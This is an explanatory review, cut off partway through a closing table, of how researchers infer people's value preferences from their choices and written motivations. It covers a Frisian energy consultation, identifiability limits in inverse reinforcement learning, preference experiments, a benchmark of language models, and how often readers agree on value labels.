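# Inferring people's values from their choices when value labels are ambiguous

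## What it means to infer values from choices

Inferring values from choices means working back from what a person did to the standards that made it seem worth doing. Someone who installs solar panels may do so for sustainability, for economic efficiency, for both, or mainly for other reasons, and the purchase looks the same in each case. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* to argue that a researcher who wants to know the reason should consider the buyer's explanation as well as the purchase.

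The difference matters to a government designing subsidies for solar panels. If it only counts how many residents prefer subsidy A to subsidy B, it learns about those two subsidies. If it knows that most residents would give up some economic efficiency for sustainability, it can use that for the next energy decision too, provided the trade-off is reasonably stable. Liscio and colleagues think it tends to be. But in *Context-specific value inference via hybrid intelligence*, Liscio (2024) also defends the proposition that people construct their value preferences while deciding, which is slightly at odds with a stable trade-off. The two claims are compatible if a person's ranking of values holds only within one kind of decision, so that an energy survey yields their ranking for energy policy but not for other areas. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, an earlier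 paper from the same group at Delft University of Technology, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) claim only this narrower kind of ranking.

### Values, motivations and labels

In this literature, a *value* is a standard, such as cost-effectiveness or self-determination, that a person uses to justify choices. A person's *value preferences* are the order of importance they give to a fixed list of values. Liscio and colleagues write this order as a ranking $R$ over a list $V$. For any two values on the list, the person either puts one above the other ($v_a \succ v_b$) or holds them equal ($v_a \sim v_b$). The ranking must also be transitive, so someone who puts cost-effectiveness above landscape and landscape above leadership must also put cost-effectiveness above leadership. Such a ranking can't represent someone who finds two values impossible to compare. Liscio and colleagues concede that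 real people may be like this, but they use complete rankings because incomplete ones are hard to combine fairly across a population.

A *motivation* is the text in which a participant explains why they made a choice. A *value label* is the name of a value that an annotator, a model or the participant attaches to that text. In their formal model, Liscio and colleagues represent each motivation only as the set of values mentioned in it. Later calculations use these labels without the text, so the text can't be used to correct a wrong label.

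Both the link between options and values and the link between texts and values can be ambiguous. A subsidy for solar panels might serve sustainability, economic efficiency, or self-determination, since it lets people make their own power. A resident who writes that they want to be rid of the energy company might be thinking of self-determination, the monthly bill, or both. Resolving one ambiguity doesn't necessarily resolve the other, and either can produce a *choice-motivation conflict*, in which the ranking estimated from choices disagrees with the values named in the motivations. For example, a resident might back a subsidy that most people connect with sustainability, then write only about money. The resident may be inconsistent, but it is just as possible that somebody mislabelled the text or that this resident never connected the subsidy with sustainability.

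*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) calls the link between options and values a *grounding*. A grounding contains one ordering for each value, which ranks the available options by how well they serve that value. Without a grounding, the name of a value doesn't determine how to rank the options. In an example from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of the workload. That paper nevertheless assumes that all agents in a domain understand the values alike, because otherwise their rankings would not be comparable. The Delft studies make a similar assumption, using one list of values and one description of each for everybody.

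### Identifying, estimating and aggregating

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri et al., 2023) divides the larger task of value inference into three steps. *Identification* means finding the values relevant to a decision, *estimation* means working out how each person ranks them, and *aggregation* means combining the individual rankings into one for the group. Both the relevant values and their ranking depend on the context. For example, a person who generally ranks freedom above safety may reverse the two during a pandemic.

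Inferring values from choices and motivations is the estimation step. It uses the list of values from identification and produces the rankings used in aggregation, so errors in one step can carry into the next. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), which studies how groups could agree on shared rankings, takes the individual rankings for one of its case studies from the Delft estimates. A doubtful label on a sentence from 2020 can therefore affect a group ranking in the 2026 paper.

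The three steps also omit value learning, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Value learning means finding out from people how far a given decision agrees with a given value, which is where the ambiguity about options arises again. The Delft studies needed some measure of this agreement before they could estimate anything, and they got one by counting labels.

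The traditional way to estimate people's value preferences is to ask them. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's Value Survey and Portrait Value Questionnaire do this with a predefined list of general values. Critics object that such lists are incomplete for any particular decision and that the answers aren't tied to a context. Liscio and colleagues (2023) add that the answers are often hypothetical and do not reflect how people behave. They cite a study that compared hypothetical judgments with real behaviour in trolley-style moral dilemmas, but it did not test a value questionnaire. The same objection also applies to some extent to inferring values from choices, since participants give up nothing when they divide points among policies in an online consultation. The complaint about context seems stronger, because a question about the energy policy of one's own municipality at least concerns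 something definite.

### The Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation

*When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) describes how wind-energy projects in Súdwest-Fryslân, in the north of the Netherlands, had led to conflict between energy companies, residents and the municipality. Before settling its energy policy for 2030, the municipality brought 45 residents together for a day in March 2020 to draft six policy options, with experts available to help. It then put the options to the wider public through a *Participatory Value Evaluation* (PVE), an online consultation in which citizens divide points among policy options and may explain why. More than 40,000 people received an invitation, and the consultation ran from 10 April to 17 May 2020.

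Each participant had 100 points. The averages below are those in the paper by Liscio and colleagues.

| Option | Policy | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The municipality takes the lead and unburdens residents | 29.05 |
| 2 | Residents do it themselves | 21.72 |
| 3 | The market determines what comes | 9.39 |
| 4 | Large-scale generation in a small number of places | 15.01 |
| 5 | Storage: the municipality becomes the battery of the Netherlands | 12.96 |
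| 6 | Become a major energy supplier for the Netherlands | 4.71 |

These averages add up to about 93. Those that Itten and Mouter report add up to 100 (31.59 for option 1, for instance), so perhaps the Delft file includes people who left points unassigned. The number of participants is 1,376 in the Delft papers and in Itten and Mouter's preprint, but 1,356 in their published article. Neither difference seems to matter much.

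After dividing the points, participants could write a motivation for each option they had given points to. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 wrote at least one, for a total of 3,229 motivations, or about 3.7 per writer on average. The other 500 divided their points without writing any motivations.

Participants were not representative of the municipality. Only 26% were women, and 62% were highly educated, compared with 26% of the population. A forum of twelve participants turned the results into recommendations, which the municipal council adopted unanimously that September.

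The value labels come from a master's thesis, *Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020). It reports that labelling a hundred motivations by hand takes about four hours. At that rate the whole set would take roughly 130 hours, which explains the interest in having a language model do it. Four annotators first learned about established theories of values, including Schwartz's. They then marked keywords in the motivations that seemed to relate to values, and agreed on a list of 18 in a consolidation round.

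In one of Kaptein's examples, a participant wrote that such a big project is typically a job for the municipality, and the labels are responsibility and leadership. Another wrote that the municipality may encourage residents to save energy by subsidising them but not by obliging them, and the labels are self-determination and support. A motivation consisting only of the word "important" received no value label. These readings are reasonable, but a second reader could easily choose differently, as readers of such texts often do.

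For their experiments Liscio and colleagues kept only values with at least 250 labels. They also dropped "necessity", which had 431, on the ground that it was not a well-formulated value and not comparable with the others. Five remained:

- **Cost-effectiveness**: the money is well spent, the project is profitable and costs stay within bounds.
- **Nature and landscape**: the environment matters, and the Frisian landscape deserves protection.
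- **Leadership**: somebody, often the municipality, takes charge and provides clarity.
- **Cooperation**: residents, groups and organisations work together on a goal.
- **Self-determination**: residents can make their own decisions about renewable energy and carry them out.

Liscio and colleagues say they kept only five of the 18 values to make the demonstration digestible and the computation manageable. That is reasonable enough for testing a method, but it discards more than half of the labels, leaving 2,098 of 4,433. The cut also makes texts look less ambiguous than the annotators found them. Without responsibility and support, Kaptein's first example keeps only leadership and the second only self-determination. Another discarded value, with 185 labels, is a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, so a ranking of the remaining five values cannot include it. The citizens' forum made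 this one of its recommendations, and the municipality later decided to buy part of a wind park so that the benefits would flow back to the community.

The number of labels per option looks like this:

| Value | Opt. 1 | Opt. 2 | Opt. 3 | Opt. 4 | Opt. 5 | Opt. 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 90 | 85 | 102 | 85 | 89 | 58 | 509 |
| Nature and landscape | 50 | 29 | 11 | 269 | 27 | 47 | 433 |
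| Leadership | 349 | 40 | 42 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 458 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 131 | 35 | 17 | 13 | 31 | 307 |
| Self-determination | 35 | 305 | 7 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 391 |
| All five | 604 | 590 | 197 | 392 | 160 | 155 | 2,098 |

Three of the values each clearly match one option. Leadership goes with the municipality taking the lead, self-determination with residents doing it themselves, and landscape with large-scale generation in a few places, which keeps wind and solar parks out of other areas. (The running text of both Delft papers lists the 349 leadership labels under option 3, but the tables list them under option 1, where they make sense.) Cost-effectiveness is spread almost evenly across the options, apparently because people cited it for whichever one they favoured.

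### From label counts to a value-option matrix

Inferring values from points requires knowing which values each option serves. Liscio and colleagues store this in a *value-option matrix*, a table with one row per value and one column per option. The entry $VO^i(v,o)$ is 1 if person $i$ considers value $v$ relevant to option $o$, and 0 otherwise.

The superscript matters, because in principle everyone has their own matrix. At the start nobody knows what it is, so Liscio and colleagues give all participants the same one and build it from the label counts: a value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations for that option, across all participants, carry its label. Cooperation has 31 labels under option 6 and gets a 1 there. It has 17 under option 4 and gets a 0. Applied to the whole table, the rule gives 21 ones out of a possible 30:

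| Value | Opt. 1 | Opt. 2 | Opt. 3 | Opt. 4 | Opt. 5 | Opt. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix in Siebert and colleagues differs in one cell: it has a 1 for cooperation under option 4, although the same paper reports only 17 labels there and uses the same threshold. This may be a misprint. If it is not, the two papers used slightly different matrices, and the 2022 calculations attributed cooperation to everyone who gave points to option 4.

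Liscio and colleagues give no argument for setting the threshold at 20. It may come from Kaptein's earlier remark that a topic with fewer than 20 occurrences is not representative. The matrix is moderately sensitive to this choice, since a threshold of 15 would produce 23 ones and a threshold of 30 would produce 18. A more serious problem is probably that the threshold is an absolute number, while some options attracted far more text than others. Nature and landscape passes with about 5% of the labels under option 2, while self-determination fails with about 10% of those under option 6.

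Partly for this reason, the columns for options 1 and 2 contain only ones. These were the two most popular options, and participants gave them, on average, just over half of their 100 points. In the matrix, those points support all five values equally, so they can't be used to infer how a participant ranks the values. The row for cost-effectiveness has a similar problem, because no option lets participants show that cost does not matter to them.

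The zeros and ones also leave out how many labels each value received, so the 349 labels for leadership under option 1 and the 20 for self-determination under option 5 both become a 1. Because the annotators labelled a value only where it supported the participant's choice, the matrix has no entry to show that an option damages a value, as when people reject a plan because it would spoil the view.

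The two ambiguities are linked because Liscio and colleagues decide which values are relevant to each option by counting labels on texts. A tendency to label motivations with leadership too often would also make leadership look relevant to more options. That would affect how everyone's points are interpreted, including those of the 500 people who wrote nothing. A different starting matrix could avoid some of this. They mention basing it on an earlier round of deliberation, participants' own reports of their value preferences, or an estimate by policy-makers, and using separate starting points for demographic groups. In the experiments, they kept the common matrix and relied on rules that change ones to zeros for each person where that person's motivations seem to justify it.

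## Why choices alone do not settle which values a person holds

The simplest estimate of a person's value preferences uses only the points they gave to each option. Liscio and colleagues call this method C. They assume that participants' choices align completely with their values, so each point given to an option also counts as a point for every value that the value-option matrix marks as relevant to that option. If $C^i$ is the list of points that participant $i$ gave to the six options, the scores of the five values are

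$$U^i = VO^i \times (C^i)^{T}$$

and sorting the scores from high to low gives the ranking.

The participant in the worked example gives 10 points to option 1 (the municipality takes the lead), 20 to option 2 (residents do it themselves), 30 to option 3 (the market), 20 to option 4 (large-scale generation in a few places), none to option 5 (storage) and 20 to option 6 (becoming a major supplier). Cost-effectiveness counts as relevant to all six options, so it scores 100. Nature and landscape scores 70 because it gets all the points except the 30 for the market. Leadership scores 60 from the first three options, cooperation scores 80 from those three and option 6, and self-determination scores 30 from options 1 and 2. The ranking is therefore cost-effectiveness, cooperation, landscape, leadership, self-determination. With the slightly different matrix printed in the 2022 paper, cooperation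 would also score 100 and tie for first.

### What the matrix fixes before anyone chooses

Liscio and colleagues point out one consequence of their matrix: cost-effectiveness comes first, or ties for first, whatever the participant chooses. The problem goes further than that. Points can't be negative, so a value that is relevant wherever another value is relevant can never score lower than it. The table below works out the difference in score for all ten pairs of values, with $c_3$ standing for the points given to option 3, and so on. (The table, and the counts and examples that follow from it, are plain arithmetic on the published matrix rather than findings of the paper.)

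| Pair | First score minus second | Can the second value win? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness, landscape | $c_3$ | No |
| Cost-effectiveness, leadership | $c_4+c_5+c_6$ | No |
| Cost-effectiveness, cooperation | $c_4+c_5$ | No |
| Cost-effectiveness, self-determination | $c_3+c_4+c_6$ | No |
| Landscape, self-determination | $c_4+c_6$ | No |
| Cooperation, leadership | $c_6$ | No |
| Landscape, leadership | $c_4+c_5+c_6-c_3$ | Yes |
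| Landscape, cooperation | $c_4+c_5-c_3$ | Yes |
| Leadership, self-determination | $c_3-c_5$ | Yes |
| Cooperation, self-determination | $c_3+c_6-c_5$ | Yes |

In six of the ten pairs of values, a participant can produce a tie but can't reverse the order. The other four pairs also constrain each other. For example, cooperation ranks above landscape only if the market gets more points than options 4 and 5 together, and in that case leadership must rank above self-determination. The method can return only five of the 120 possible strict orderings of the five values.

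Options 1 and 2 count as serving all five values, so their points add equally to every value's total and don't affect the ranking. Whether leadership ranks above self-determination therefore depends only on whether the participant gave more points to the market or to storage. If someone gives 90 points to the municipality taking the lead and 10 to storage, self-determination ties for first with 100 points and leadership ties for last with 90, even though leadership is by far the most common label on motivations for the option that received the 90 points.

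Someone who gives all 100 points to the option of residents doing it themselves gets a five-way tie. Spreading the points evenly over the six options is about as close as the survey allows to having no preference, yet it produces an almost complete ranking: cost-effectiveness, landscape, cooperation, and then leadership and self-determination together. This ranking follows the number of ones in each row of the matrix. Liscio and colleagues report the same average ranking for method C across real participants, if leadership and self-determination are treated as tied because their average positions did not differ significantly. That average therefore probably reflects the matrix more than the residents' values.

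Moving the threshold for relevance doesn't necessarily help. If it were 30 labels instead of 20, the matrix would fix the order of seven pairs of values, and self-determination could never outrank leadership or cooperation. It would help more to improve the options. For every pair of values, the survey needs one option that serves the first but not the second, and another that does the reverse. Five options that each served a single value would allow all 120 rankings, though real energy policies rarely serve only one value.

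Two residents with identical points would still get identical rankings, even if one backed large-scale generation because it is cheap and the other backed it to keep turbines out of the other villages.

### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this for inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's wants from its actions. They describe a person by two hidden parts. The *reward function* $R$ scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. The *planner* $p$ turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's reasoning, including their biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what they would do in every situation,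 so $p(R)=\pi$.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for an observer, who knows a person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and only has to split it into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Even then, every reward function fits the policy, because any reward function $R$ can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$.

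In the energy survey, a resident who gives 60 points to the option of residents doing it themselves may want self-determination and choose accordingly. They may also want the lowest possible bill and wrongly believe that home-made power is cheapest, or want large wind parks and have misread the question. Each explanation combines a different value with a different way of choosing, but all three lead to the same 60 points.

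Armstrong and Mindermann separate the ambiguity between wants and mistakes from two milder kinds. The first is harmless, because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change what the person prefers. The second arises when different wants lead to the same best action in one environment, and an observer can resolve it by watching the person in enough other environments. This doesn't resolve the ambiguity between wants and mistakes, since the person could be making mistakes in every environment.

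When every hypothesis fits the data, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing (its Kolmogorov complexity). Their argument that simplicity fails here goes as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also generate it, because one only has to apply the planner to the rewards. The policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
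2. Given the policy, a very short program can build pairs that nobody would accept. In one, the person wants nothing and carries out the policy mechanically. In another, the person's only want is to do whatever the policy prescribes. In a third, the person hates doing what the policy prescribes and always picks the action they like least.
3. These absurd pairs cost little more than the policy itself, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.
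4. Any sensible pair also has a twin with both signs reversed, a person who wants the exact opposite and reliably works against their own wants. The twin behaves identically and is about equally complex.
5. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to contain a great deal of detail about how each bias affects each decision.

The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. A language could be designed to give the sensible pair the shortest program, but that would build the answer into the choice of language. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that simplicity still fails to single out the sensible pair when it is measured by running time as well as program length.

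The claim that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture, and its proponents say their case for it is mostly qualitative. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include the size of that effect for each good. The proponents also note that people disagree about what counts as irrational, both across and within cultures, and that philosophers have long looked for a formula without finding one.

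These reasons show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the alternatives. Human behaviour comes from a messy brain, so the policy is very complex too. The shortest program for the policy might well use something like real wants and real biases. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the absurd ones, which start from the policy, would be slightly longer. The long search for a formula is also weak evidence, since physicists haven't finished their search either and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The best response is probably that behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a want from a bias. Most people would call it a bias to pay more because of an irrelevant number, but not to pay more for better-tasting chocolate, even though the behaviour in both cases is paying more.

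The reversed hypothesis is harder to rule out. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability. If reversing both signs adds three bits, the reversed hypothesis is still an eighth as likely as the original, which is a concern because it assigns the person the opposite values.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which one choice has two plausibly human explanations. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger, and she calls. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites in that hand. Examining the procedure in Alice's head could show which explanation is right if an observer knew which part of it represented the cards and which represented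 Bob's behaviour.

When different sets of preferences predict exactly the same choices, picking the right one still matters to anyone who wants to act on a person's behalf. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares such preferences to general relativity and a rival theory with strictly identical predictions. No data can separate the two theories, but a physicist can use either, and in most sciences this kind of equivalence does no harm. Similarly, a municipality that only wants to predict how residents will divide their next 100 points can use any pair that fits. If it wants to give them what they value, some of those pairs would lead it to make serious mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent acting on a compatible reward function can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

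### What added assumptions can do

They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree on when somebody else is being irrational. One example is that people rarely pick what they like least, which rules out the reversed twin.

Liscio and colleagues cite this work as a reason to use participants' written motivations in addition to their points. That seems right, but writing a motivation is also behaviour, so it is part of the policy that the theorem already takes as known. Motivations help only if one also assumes that people usually report the reasons they acted on. This assumption is plausible, though Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating a person's view of their own values as final, since even the order of the questions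 can change it.

Later work has mostly accepted the limit and studied what particular assumptions can achieve. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both groups usually assume that people maximise expected reward, given their beliefs, with some random variation. Even this strong assumption isn't enough. How often someone takes each action reveals only differences in value between actions, and there are far too many unknowns. With $|S|$ situations and $|A|$ actions, their count is

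$$1+|S|(|A|-1)+|S|^2|A|$$

unknowns against $|S|(|A|-1)$ observable choice probabilities. For ten situations and three actions, that is 321 against 20.

Researchers therefore assume part of the answer in advance. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win, then inferred what each server believed about the chances of different serves. That assumption is safe in tennis, but an energy consultation is trying to find out what residents want, so the researcher would have to assume what they believe about each option instead. The common value-option matrix does roughly this.

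Such assumptions can work well when the aim is practical. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model, fitted to 110 million trips, that inferred how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. If the routes are good, it hardly matters whether the model has the drivers' reasons right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish imitating someone, where inferring the wrong preferences may do no harm, from understanding what the person wants, which requires inferring their real preferences.

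Skalse and Abate think that nobody will ever completely remove either the ambiguity or the errors in models of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they ask how much a wrong model distorts the inferred preferences. Among the earlier studies they review, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred preferences, but that these errors shrink as the models improve. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step and ran into serious practical difficulties. Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between can be catastrophic. This mistake could easily occur in a survey with six policies, because some participants may have stopped reading after the second.

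Having the right model isn't always enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers agents whose impatience changes with the length of the delay, as human impatience seems to. It proves that observing such agents doesn't give an algorithm enough information to work out the best policy for them. Energy choices for 2030 involve a delay, so the result is at least relevant to the Frisian survey, although dividing points once is much simpler than the sequences of actions in the theorem.

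### Experiments that pull motives apart

More data of the same kind can't fix these problems, as a short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same records of a person's life, but the person prefers action $a_0$ in one and $a_1$ in the other. A procedure that uses only the records must pick each action with the same probability in both worlds, and its probabilities of picking $a_0$ and $a_1$ add up to at most one. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, however long the records are. To do better, the observer needs data that would differ between the two worlds, which an experimenter can get by choosing which options to offer.

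According to *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026), if the options people face may depend on their preferences, then any data are consistent with everyone choosing rationally, though the data still narrow down what the preferences could be. Experimenters can prevent this dependence by assigning options at random. The energy survey prevented it by showing everyone the same six options, but that left no way to observe how choices changed when the options did.

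Adding an option can be informative too. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models people in whom an intuitive and a deliberate system both influence every choice. In that model, choices between two options can't reveal the deliberate system's ranking, and a ranking inferred from them can be the exact reverse of the true one. To recover the true ranking of three options, a researcher has to take each pair, add the remaining option, and observe how the odds between the original two change. Many residents probably divided their points partly on instinct, and if so, the same caution applies to them.

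#### Randomised payoffs

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, took this approach to how people value their own and others' gains. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides what both players get. In the usual version, the chooser divides a fixed sum. As long as the chooser is ahead, giving more to the other player also narrows the gap between them, so generosity and dislike of inequality lead to the same choice.

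Stanley and colleagues instead had the chooser pick between two allocations, with all four payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5. This gives $5^4=625$ possible games, some of which separate the two motives. For example, if the options are (3, 3) and (3, 5), with the chooser's payoff first, someone who wants the other player to do well picks (3, 5), and someone who dislikes inequality picks (3, 3).

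The same two players met over several rounds, and participants took turns choosing and predicting their partner's choices. The predictions gave separate evidence about what people believe others want, which choices alone mix up with what they want themselves. To describe the wants, Stanley and colleagues compared 526 candidate formulas. A typical one gives an allocation the value

$$U = V_{ii}\,\pi_i^{\gamma} + V_{ij}\,\pi_j^{\gamma} - \alpha\,\max(\pi_j-\pi_i,0)^{\gamma} - \beta\,\max(\pi_i-\pi_j,0)^{\gamma}$$

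where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the payoffs of the chooser and the other player. $V_{ii}$ is self-interest and $V_{ij}$ altruism, while $\alpha$ measures dislike of being behind (envy) and $\beta$ dislike of being ahead (guilt). The exponent $\gamma$ lets large amounts count for more or less than proportionally.

The chance of picking allocation A over allocation B is $e^{U(A)/\tau}/(e^{U(A)/\tau}+e^{U(B)/\tau})$, where a higher $\tau$ means more random choices. The Utility Bayesian Model describes how an observer learns these numbers about someone else. The observer starts with a range of possibilities for each number and, after every choice, gives more weight to those that made the choice likely.

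In one experiment participants predicted artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had set in advance, so there was a known right answer. The model matched participants' predictions, of these agents and of each other, better than non-Bayesian alternatives did, and better than more than 15,000 models that sort people into types. As for the choosers themselves, the best formula had seven parameters and gave these results:

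- Most people put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff, but about nine times as much on their own.
- They disliked being ahead more than being behind, which is the reverse of the standard finding. Predictors initially expected the standard order.
- Antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates suggest.

The energy survey could not have produced numbers like these. Each participant divided their points only once, so the points don't show how consistent each person was. A ranking also doesn't show whether the top value matters slightly more than the second or nine times as much.

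But the experiment also depends on assumptions. Reversing the signs of both $U$ and $\tau$ in the choice formula leaves every probability unchanged, so the data can't rule out a person who wants the opposite and always acts against what they want. Stanley and colleagues exclude this person by allowing only positive values of $\tau$. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and a very reasonable one.

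Another gap in the formula above is that people with different values can make the same choices. When $\gamma=1$, raising self-interest and guilt by some amount and lowering altruism and envy by the same amount leaves the value of every allocation unchanged. For example, suppose one person has self-interest 0.5, altruism 0.3, envy 0.2 and no guilt, and another has self-interest 0.7, altruism 0.1, no envy and guilt 0.2. They would choose identically in all 625 games. The allocation (4, 1) is worth 2.3 to both of them, and (1, 4) is worth 1.1 to both.

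The seven-parameter formula that Stanley and colleagues selected may avoid this problem, because in it people's sensitivity to others' payoffs and to inequality grows faster than the amounts do. But then separating altruism from guilt depends partly on the exact shape of a curve, so the estimates for those two motives deserve a bit less confidence than the one for self-interest. Stanley and colleagues report a similar limit. With so few rounds, they could not separate a predictor's belief that their partner chooses randomly from randomness in the predictor's own answers.

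#### Tying values to surface features

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the observers. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values autonomy or that they like family doctors. The choices fit both explanations equally well. Only a choice where the two features don't go together can distinguish them, such as one between a specialist who takes time to explain treatments and a family doctor who doesn't.

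The benchmark deliberately creates this ambiguity. It shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers an option with one value and surface feature (such as avoiding harm, in formal language) over an option with another value and surface feature (such as justice, in informal language). It then swaps the surface features, so that the option that avoids harm is in informal language and the just option is in formal language, and the model has to predict which one the user would choose. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the surface feature.

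The values come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties and from Schwartz's theory. For the surface features, Ashkinaze and colleagues had a language model propose contrasts, then kept 20 that crowdworkers rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. On a scale from −2 (deep value) to +2 (shallow preference), raters gave the values an average of −0.98 and the proposed surface features 0.34. The researchers combined the values and the selected features into 50 pairings for each of eight settings, such as healthcare and law. They tested each pairing with three lengths of history and ten questions per length, for a total of 12,000 questions.

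Across nine models then in wide use, the average rate was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. Larger models scored slightly lower than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to follow the underlying value raised the rates somewhat, but not to 0.5.

The users' histories don't show what they cared about, because value and style predicted every earlier choice equally well. A user who likes formal language would have left the same record. The score of 0.30 therefore measures which explanation models prefer when the evidence is even, not whether they missed what users cared about. Ashkinaze and colleagues add their own judgement that the value is the better guess. That judgement is defensible when the alternative is a writing style, but much less obvious when both candidates are values, as with landscape and cost in the energy survey. Still, the result suggests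 that a researcher who asks a language model why someone made a choice shouldn't expect it to favour the value by default, although models newer than these nine might behave differently.

An energy consultation could use the same design. The first option in Súdwest-Fryslân combined municipal leadership with less work for residents, so nobody can tell from its points which of these participants wanted. If a random half of the participants had seen a version in which the municipality leads but residents arrange their own installation, the drop in points would have shown how much of the support was for convenience. Several such variations, answered over several rounds, could also have given rough weights for each participant's values.

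This would have drawbacks. Participants would judge some policies that the municipality did not intend to carry out, and the questionnaire would be longer. It would also separate only the motives that the designers had thought of. Unless they had also varied the distribution of benefits and burdens, a resident who cared mostly about fairness would have seemed to choose at random.

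## How far readers and language models agree on value labels

Written motivations can reveal different values among residents who divided their points identically. This only works if readers can tell which value a motivation expresses, and if its writer had that value in mind.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some values have overlapping definitions. In Schwartz's theory, benevolence is concern for the people close to oneself, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, warn that confusing the two can turn a demand for equal access into a story about charity. The Frisian list also has overlapping values, such as responsibility and leadership. Kaptein's annotators attached both values to the sentence about big projects being a job for the municipality.

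Other texts only imply a value. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in new ideas. One annotator labelled it universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal opportunity. Another chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because more parties would solve problems better and so keep citizens safer. The argument mentions neither equality nor safety, so both annotators had to infer the values they chose.

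Readers can also understand the same value differently. *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people in Brazil associated protecting the environment with saving water, while people in the UK associated it with recycling. The Frisian value "nature and landscape" covers both the environment and the look of the countryside, so one reader might apply it to a plea for more wind turbines and another to a plea for fewer.

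These sources of ambiguity need different remedies. A researcher can merge or redefine overlapping values, and can ask a writer which value they meant to express in a vague sentence. But the writer may confirm a label while understanding the value differently from the researcher.

Many texts have several of these problems at once. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a social media post saying that not all disabilities are visible. All the annotators agreed that it expressed concern for everyone's welfare and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Some apparently read the post as a reminder to be humble about judging strangers. That reading depends both on what they took the post to imply and on what they count as humility.

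### How often readers agree

In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five computer science students to label 50 motivations from the Frisian survey. Most other studies use longer or more public texts. The longest are transcripts of two-hour interviews with people in China, which six experts in ethnographic analysis read for *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026).

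| Study | Texts | Readers | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | 50 energy survey motivations | 5 students | Give any number of 20 values | Fleiss' kappa 0.014 |
| Epstein and colleagues | 5,211 posts on X | 1,079 Americans, typically 6 per post | Rate 19 values from 0 to 6 | Average rank correlation 0.201 |
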